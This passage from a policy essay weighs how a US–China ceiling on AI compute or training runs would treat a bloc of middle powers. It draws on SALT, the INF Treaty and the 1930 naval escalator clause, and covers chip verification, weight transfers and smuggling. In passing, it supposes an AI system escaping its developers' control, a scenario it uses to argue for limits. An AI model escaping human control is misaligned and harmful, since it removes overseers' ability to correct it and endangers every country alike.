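The level of the limit also matters. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when training a model. At that speed, the 27,500 chips that Noetra plans to use could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about a day, and the actual chips are newer and faster. A project far too small to challenge the leading American companies could therefore break that limit almost at once. If the United States and China instead set the limit near today's frontier, a bloc might need years and a great deal of money to reach it.

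A small bloc could also save money through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Winter-Levy describes a future in which the leading companies manage to prevent this. A poorly funded bloc would then fall far behind. If the companies cannot prevent it, the bloc could stay fairly close to the frontier while spending far less than they do, and it would matter more than its share of the world's chips suggests.

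### Inspectors and brokers

Middle powers might instead make a limit easier to agree on. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model, and Scher and colleagues rely heavily on counting chips to provide it. Counting them is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them.

Many of those companies are in middle powers. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography systems that print circuits on silicon, along with optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Their governments could report where the equipment and components went, and new chips would be hard to track without their help. The draft agreement also allows the Executive Council to admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development", which should describe several of these suppliers.

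The middle powers could also supply members for the council of experts that Finke discusses, which would advise on when it was safe to relax the limit. Judging by the blueprint's figures on researchers, they would have plenty of candidates.

The blueprint says these countries can act as "trusted brokers", but it is discussing the adoption of AI by businesses. It argues that strong data protection and reliable courts would make customers more willing to use a bloc's systems. The same qualities would be useful in a treaty inspector, but Chinese officials may trust European courts less than European companies do.

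A bloc that was building frontier AI would also have a conflict of interest. Its inspectors would visit its main competitors' data centres and might learn things that helped its own developers. Countries without a frontier project would be better suited to carry out inspections.

Close ties to Washington would make neutrality even harder. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that says countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. But a government that accepted such terms would struggle to convince Beijing that it was an independent broker.

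It is also unclear how much the two leaders want outside help. American and Chinese officials discussed their channel for AI incidents directly with each other, and Scher and colleagues' draft gives special weight to each country's own efforts to check on the other. Middle powers could probably help most by sharing information about the chip supply chain, which they could do without building a frontier model. The brokerage argument is therefore a better case for cooperation among chip suppliers than for joint AI development.

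### Protection against a deal between the two leaders

A US–China agreement might be good for the world and still treat other countries badly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would at first hold every seat on the council, and states that rejected the rules could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement easier to adjust because fewer governments have to approve each change.

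The draft would also preserve the leaders' advantage, because it bans new training runs above the limit but allows the use of existing models. American and Chinese companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, while a European or Japanese company could not train one to match them until the halt ended, which might take decades.

Middle powers have already seen how suddenly they can lose access to American AI. In 2026 the American company Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model, Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy writes, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a more limited model for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

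The United States did this alone, and countries without access to Mythos could still use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. US–China rivalry now gives other countries some choice of supplier, but they might lose it if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict advanced models together.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without their own frontier models must either depend on the leaders or fall behind them. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. The leaders would find it harder to ignore a bloc with its own models when writing the rules.

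But a bloc that wanted its own models for protection would have a strong reason to reject a limit on training them. Members who mainly wanted a say in the rules could offer to stop training their own models in return for seats on the council and guaranteed access to the leaders' systems. If they thought only their own frontier models could keep them safe, however, the project would obstruct a limit even though its purpose was defensive.

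A newsletter post published by Forethought, a research organisation, advises liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to protect themselves in another way, by helping the United States compete with China and using America's need for them as leverage. That leverage would shrink if the two countries agreed to stop racing. Countries that relied on it could therefore lose from a US–China limit even if they had never tried to build a frontier model, and they might lobby Washington against such a limit.

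Middle powers could also use their leverage to press for limits. Winter-Levy thinks controlling a supply-chain chokepoint would be valuable in almost any future, chiefly because it would help a country keep its access to frontier AI. A government more worried about the technology itself could supply memory or lithography equipment only if the United States and China reached an agreement. Brookings advises against using such supplies as a weapon, because doing so could cause the confrontation with Washington that middle powers want to avoid. The threat would also fall mainly on the United States and its suppliers, because China already cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines.

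The bloc could take a less hostile approach by promising in advance to stop wherever the two leaders stopped and letting them inspect its data centres. If the leaders believed the promise, neither would have to fear that the bloc would overtake it. The members would give up some of the independence they had hoped to gain, but they would have a good claim to help set the limit.

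## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Nobody has yet negotiated a US–China ceiling on compute. There is good data on who has the world's AI chips, but we can only guess, based on the superpowers' dispute over Britain and France, how Washington and Beijing would argue about a third group of developers. That dispute depended mainly on whose side the allies were on, how large their forces were compared with the ceiling, which unit the negotiators counted, and how much help Washington gave them.

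### Whose side the compute is on

The Soviet Union complained about both American weapons stationed abroad and weapons that belonged to America's allies. AI has a counterpart to each, since American companies run data centres in other countries and some of those countries also have their own chips.

Beijing would almost certainly want to count American-owned data centres abroad, because a ceiling that covered only US territory would not stop an American company from training a forbidden model in Norway. Washington would find it hard to object, because it already treats computing power that Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia as Chinese. In November 2026 it began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to DIGITIMES's *美國限制中國AI算力外援 星馬資料中心遭波及* (2026). CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026)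 explains that the aim was to close a loophole used by Chinese firms.

Control is harder to establish than ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain but Swiss territory hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. According to the report, neither the location of the headquarters nor that of the work establishes government control by itself. In the Norwegian example, the United States could regulate the company and Norway could inspect the building, so a treaty would probably need help from both.

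Chips that allies own are a closer match for British and French missiles. The most defensible Soviet position was that a third country's missiles should count if they could reach the Soviet Union and their owner would probably fight on the American side. For AI, the equivalent test is whether an allied bloc could and would let Washington use its best models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an American-led partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Beijing would surely count that project as American. A bloc that Europeans and East Asians built to depend less on Washington would be more like de Gaulle's France, but Brezhnev wanted to count French forces too.

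Which side a country is on matters much less if the purpose of the limit is safety. Kissinger could tell Ford that British and French missiles threatened only the Soviet Union. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would threaten both the United States and China, whoever had built it. Both would then object to the bloc, and compensating China with a larger allowance would not make either of them safer. Such compensation makes sense only when a limit is meant to preserve a balance of power.

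### A ceiling with a bloc outside it

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. Epoch AI tracks the industry through customs records and company disclosures.

Suppose the world's present AI computing capacity is 100 units, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. A high ceiling of 75 units each would let both keep all their capacity. A low ceiling of 10 units each would hold China where it is and force the United States to shut down or hand over 62. The table adds a bloc outside the treaty, with either 5 or 15 units, and shows what would happen if its compute counted against the American ceiling.

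| Ceiling for each party | Bloc's compute | Third-party share | Left for the United States if the bloc counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 7% | 70 |
| 75 | 15 | 20% | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 150% | Nothing; the bloc alone is 5 over |

With the high ceiling and the small bloc, the share is close to SALT II's 5.7 per cent, and the United States would lose only 2 of its 72 units if the bloc were counted. With the low ceiling and the large bloc, the Western side would be over the limit even if the United States gave up all its AI chips. That is worse than Andropov's 1982 offer, under which British and French missiles exactly filled the Western allowance.

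Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's compute, and all other countries except the United States and China about 11 per cent. Europe alone could therefore form the smaller bloc, but a bloc with 15 per cent would also need almost all the others that have AI chips, including several with no plans to join such a bloc.

Some of that compute would also belong to American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. That figure counts compute by owner, while the 72 per cent for the United States counts it by location, and the two only partly overlap. Negotiators would have to choose one method, or an American-owned data centre in Ireland could be counted in both the American and European totals.

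The figure for China is uncertain as well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a bloc with 5 per cent of them would have about 855,000. The gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is larger than that bloc's entire stock. Washington and Beijing might well argue about how many chips China has before they discuss anyone else's.

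An extra allowance would also be less useful to China than it would have been to the Soviet Union. In 1974 Moscow already had more launchers than Washington and could have filled a higher limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the ceiling were 75 units, a country with 10 would gain nothing from permission to have 80 or 90. Beijing would be more likely to ask for a lower American ceiling or looser export controls, much as Brezhnev gave up his claim to 200 extra launchers and avoided new limits on heavy missiles.

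### Chips, training runs and capability

The example uses chip counts because chips are the easiest thing to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares three things inspectors might check, each of which has a rough nuclear counterpart.

| Unit | Nuclear counterpart | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
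| Chips | Launchers | Visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Better software gets more out of each chip |
| Training compute | Warheads | Examine records of chip use and re-run part of the work | Several small sites can train one model together |
| Measured capability | The damage a force could do | Test a model after confirming that it is the right one | The science of testing is young |

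Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of chips could begin immediately. They think it is much harder to prove that a data centre is not taking part in a large training run, partly because sites with as few as 5,000 chips might combine their work over a network. Belfield points out that testing models also has a drawback, since governments often learn what a system can do only after the developer has trained it.

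SALT negotiators limited missile launchers, which they could see, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. Something similar would happen under a ceiling on chips alone. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of computation rapidly become more capable as algorithms and data improve. The ceiling would therefore restrain developers less each year, even if everyone obeyed it.

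The bloc's apparent size would also depend on what is counted. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China with nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. A middle-power bloc would look tiny by that measure, but 18 per cent of the chips are located in other countries. European negotiators would presumably cite the share of training compute, and Chinese negotiators the share of chips. The share of chips is the better guide to what a bloc could do next, because chips now used to answer customers' questions could be used for training.

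Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, although the United States has about seven times China's compute. A bloc with half of China's compute might therefore be less far behind in capability than in compute, especially if it started from an open-weight model that someone else had trained.

### Missile sales, chip sales and access to models

Britain could fire its American-made missiles without American permission, and if the United States had stopped supplying it, its force would have weakened only over years. Chips are similar. A bloc that had bought 100,000 of them could keep using them if Washington stopped further sales, although they would soon be slow compared with newer ones.

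A supplier can immediately end access to a model over the internet, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos in 2026. An ally that relied on such access would have nothing like an independent deterrent. Beijing would have little reason to count the ally's access separately, since the model would already be part of the American total.

A copy of the model itself is the most serious kind of transfer. A trained model is made up of numbers, called weights, stored in files that anyone can copy. When the United States sold Britain missiles, Britain got only enough for four submarines. If an American company gave one ally the weights of a frontier model, that ally could run the model in every data centre it had and pass it on to others, and Washington could not take it back.

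Chip sales are also harder to follow than missile sales, which went from one government to another. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government was struggling to enforce the new American rules because it lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He has asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Both sides would have complaints about transfers in an AI treaty, whereas in SALT the complaints came mostly from Moscow.

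### What has no nuclear counterpart

Washington would have more power over this bloc than it had over France. France built its own missiles, whereas the bloc's likely members would buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, fewer than for any of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting governments control. American negotiators told Moscow that they could not bargain with weapons they did not command. Beijing could fairly reply that Washington can bargain over the bloc's AI because it can refuse to supply the chips.

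The American government would, however, have less control over AI compute than it had over the missiles limited by SALT. It owned all the American missiles that SALT covered, whereas private companies own most of the compute. To comply with an AI treaty, it would have to make those companies stop using equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, probably through legislation, and prevent them from moving the work abroad or selling the chips there.

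AI also changes too fast for negotiations as slow as the nuclear ones. SALT II took seven years, and Moscow knew more than a decade in advance that Trident was coming. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a bloc outside a freeze grew at that rate, its compute would triple from 5 units to 15 in eleven months, possibly before diplomats had agreed on how to measure it.

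The most important difference is that a small AI developer might overtake the leaders. Britain could have doubled its 64 missiles and still been unable to disarm the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. If a developer reached that point while the United States and China were not advancing, it could overtake them even from far behind. This is a forecast, and a bloc short of chips might never reach that point. But the possibility makes a small third-party share less reassuring than it was in SALT.

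### Devices from the nuclear treaties

In 1972, Semenov stated that Moscow had a right to match new allied submarines, which let both sides sign without settling the dispute. China could make a similar statement about allied compute. Semenov's claim did no harm because he had already allowed for every submarine that Britain and France put into service during the agreement's five-year term. Allied compute, however, might cross a Chinese threshold within the first year. The United States and China would then face the dispute they had postponed, and the treaty would be at risk.

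High ceilings made British and French forces easy to ignore in SALT, and the table suggests that high ceilings on compute would make a small bloc easy to ignore too. But at the recent growth rate, a party would reach a ceiling set at twice its present compute in about seven months. Until then the ceiling would not restrain it, which would defeat the purpose if the governments signed because they thought the technology was dangerous.

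Scher and colleagues propose a limit on the size of each training run, and most of this arithmetic does not apply to such a cap. The number of chips on each side would matter less. An allowance for China could only mean permission to train a bigger model than anyone else, which Washington would be very unlikely to grant. In this respect the cap resembles the INF Treaty's limit of zero, but it would still fail if the bloc ignored it.

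A non-circumvention clause looks more useful for AI than it was in SALT II, because so much of the bloc's strength would come from American suppliers. It would need to be more exact than Article XII, which never defined circumvention. The 1922 naval treaty more plainly barred each party from giving or selling warships to foreign navies. An AI version could bar each party from giving outsiders the weights of any model above the limit, and from letting its companies train such models abroad. The ban on sharing weights might hurt China more, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. As in START I, the parties might have to exempt some existing arrangements.

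In a parallel freeze, the bloc would stay outside the treaty but promise to stop for as long as the United States and China did. Kohl made a similar promise when he agreed to scrap West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, but these were ageing weapons that he could not arm without the Americans. A bloc with a second-rate model and American chips would be in a similar position and might accept. A bloc that relied on its own frontier model for its security would be more like Britain or France, and would probably refuse.

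Governments can also let outsiders join a treaty in stages. Article 24 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did this for France and Italy, which had taken part in the conference but could not accept its tonnage limits. According to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, most of the treaty would bind the two countries once they ratified it. The tonnage limits, in Part III, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan until all five countries agreed on terms. The five never agreed, but the arrangement shows that a government can accept some of a treaty's rules without accepting its limits on quantity. Middle powers could likewise accept inspections and a ban on sharing model weights from the start, and negotiate limits on compute later.

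### The escalator clause of 1930

The same treaty contained a device that none of the US–Soviet agreements copied. Britain was worried about signing a limit while France and Italy, rivals in the Mediterranean, remained free to build. The three governments therefore added Article 21, which people came to call the escalator clause. It worked as follows:

1. A party decides that new warships built by a country outside Part III have materially affected its national security.
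2. It tells the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needs, in which class of ship, and why.
3. It may then make the increase. It does not need their consent.
4. The other two may each make a proportionate increase in the same class.
5. All three consult through diplomatic channels.

The 1922 treaty also dealt with threats to a party's security, but it required a conference and agreement on any change. The new clause let a government act first. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that a country would have to "get up and say her security is menaced", and that public opinion would stop governments from doing so lightly (the New Zealand Herald's *London Naval Treaty*, 1930). The British prime minister thought there was very little danger that anyone would use the clause, according to The Spectator (1930). Some Americans complained that the clause undermined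 equality with Britain, but changed their minds when they reflected that, without it, the United States might feel obliged to help a Britain that the treaty had left too weak.

The clause did not settle how to count outsiders. In April 1930 an MP asked whether Britain would consider the French and Italian navies together. Philip Snowden, the chancellor of the exchequer, replied that the clause was not aimed at "any special fleet or combination of fleets" (Hansard 1930).

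Nobody invoked the clause for six years. In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that European countries outside the limits were building or planning more than 70 submarines, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers to replace 117 old ones. Washington had encouraged Britain to use the clause instead of seeking a private arrangement. Hull's June telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, reserved the American right to a proportionate increase. The United States had the same limit as Britain, so it kept 40,000 extra tons as well.

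Japan's limit for destroyers was 105,500 tons, and the same proportion of that was about 28,000 tons. Japan did not have enough old destroyers to reach this figure, so it proposed to keep 11,059 tons of them and make up most of the rest with 15,598 tons of submarines, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936). Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the class that Britain had named, so Washington suggested that Japan invoke the clause on its own account, and Japan agreed. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American view that Japan was entitled to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines.

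A worry about submarines in the Mediterranean had led to more submarines in the Pacific. The practical effect was small, and a British official told the American ambassador, Bingham, that his government did not find the old Japanese submarines very alarming (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). When Britain decided that December to use the clause again for five old cruisers, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, said it might affect what other countries scrapped but not what they built (Hansard, 1936). The treaty expired two weeks later, and Japan had already decided not to renew it. The clause had helped Britain to sign in 1930 and had kept the 1936 increases within the rules, but it never faced a large challenge from outside while the parties still wanted the treaty.

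### Would an escalator work for AI?

An escalator clause would not have satisfied Moscow. Suppose again that each superpower has 1,000 missiles and America's allies have 150, and the allies then add 50. The Soviet Union invokes the clause and goes to 1,050, but the United States may do the same. If it does, the Soviet Union has 1,050 missiles against 1,250, and the gap has grown from 150 to 200. The clause protects the parties against an outsider that worries them both, or that worries one of them while the other adds no missiles, but it cannot correct an imbalance when the outsider is the other party's ally.

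An escalator clause therefore suits an independent AI bloc better than a pro-American one. Its main advantage is that a government alarmed by the bloc could respond without leaving the treaty. Finke's proposal relies on withdrawal at four months' notice, and Finke's survey of treaties does not include the 1930 one. Inspections would probably end if China withdrew, but if it used an escalator clause, inspectors could stay in the data centres while the ceiling rose.

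Growth by one outsider could lead everyone else to expand too. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 10 units each, suppose the bloc grows from 5 to 15 and China claims 10 more to match. The United States may then add 10 as well. The combined total would rise from 25 units to 55, and only 10 of the extra 30 would be the bloc's. The treaty would then come close to failing in its purpose of slowing a dangerous technology.

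A safer version would take the judgement away from the party that wanted to expand. Inspectors could certify that an outsider had passed an agreed level, the parties could consult before any increase, and the increase could lapse if the outsider stopped. Governments might find this too restrictive. The three naval powers insisted on judging their own needs, even though ships took years to build and anyone could see them in a harbour.

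Secrecy would be a harder problem. A later naval treaty, signed in 1936, limited the size of ships instead of total tonnage, much as a cap on training runs would limit the size of each model. It also had escalator provisions. In March 1938 Washington wanted to use them to build larger battleships because it suspected that Japan, which had not signed, was already building them. Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of this. He relied on Japan's refusal to give any information about its naval building. An AI bloc that kept its training runs secret would give the United States and China the same excuse to exceed their limit, even if the bloc had stayed below it.
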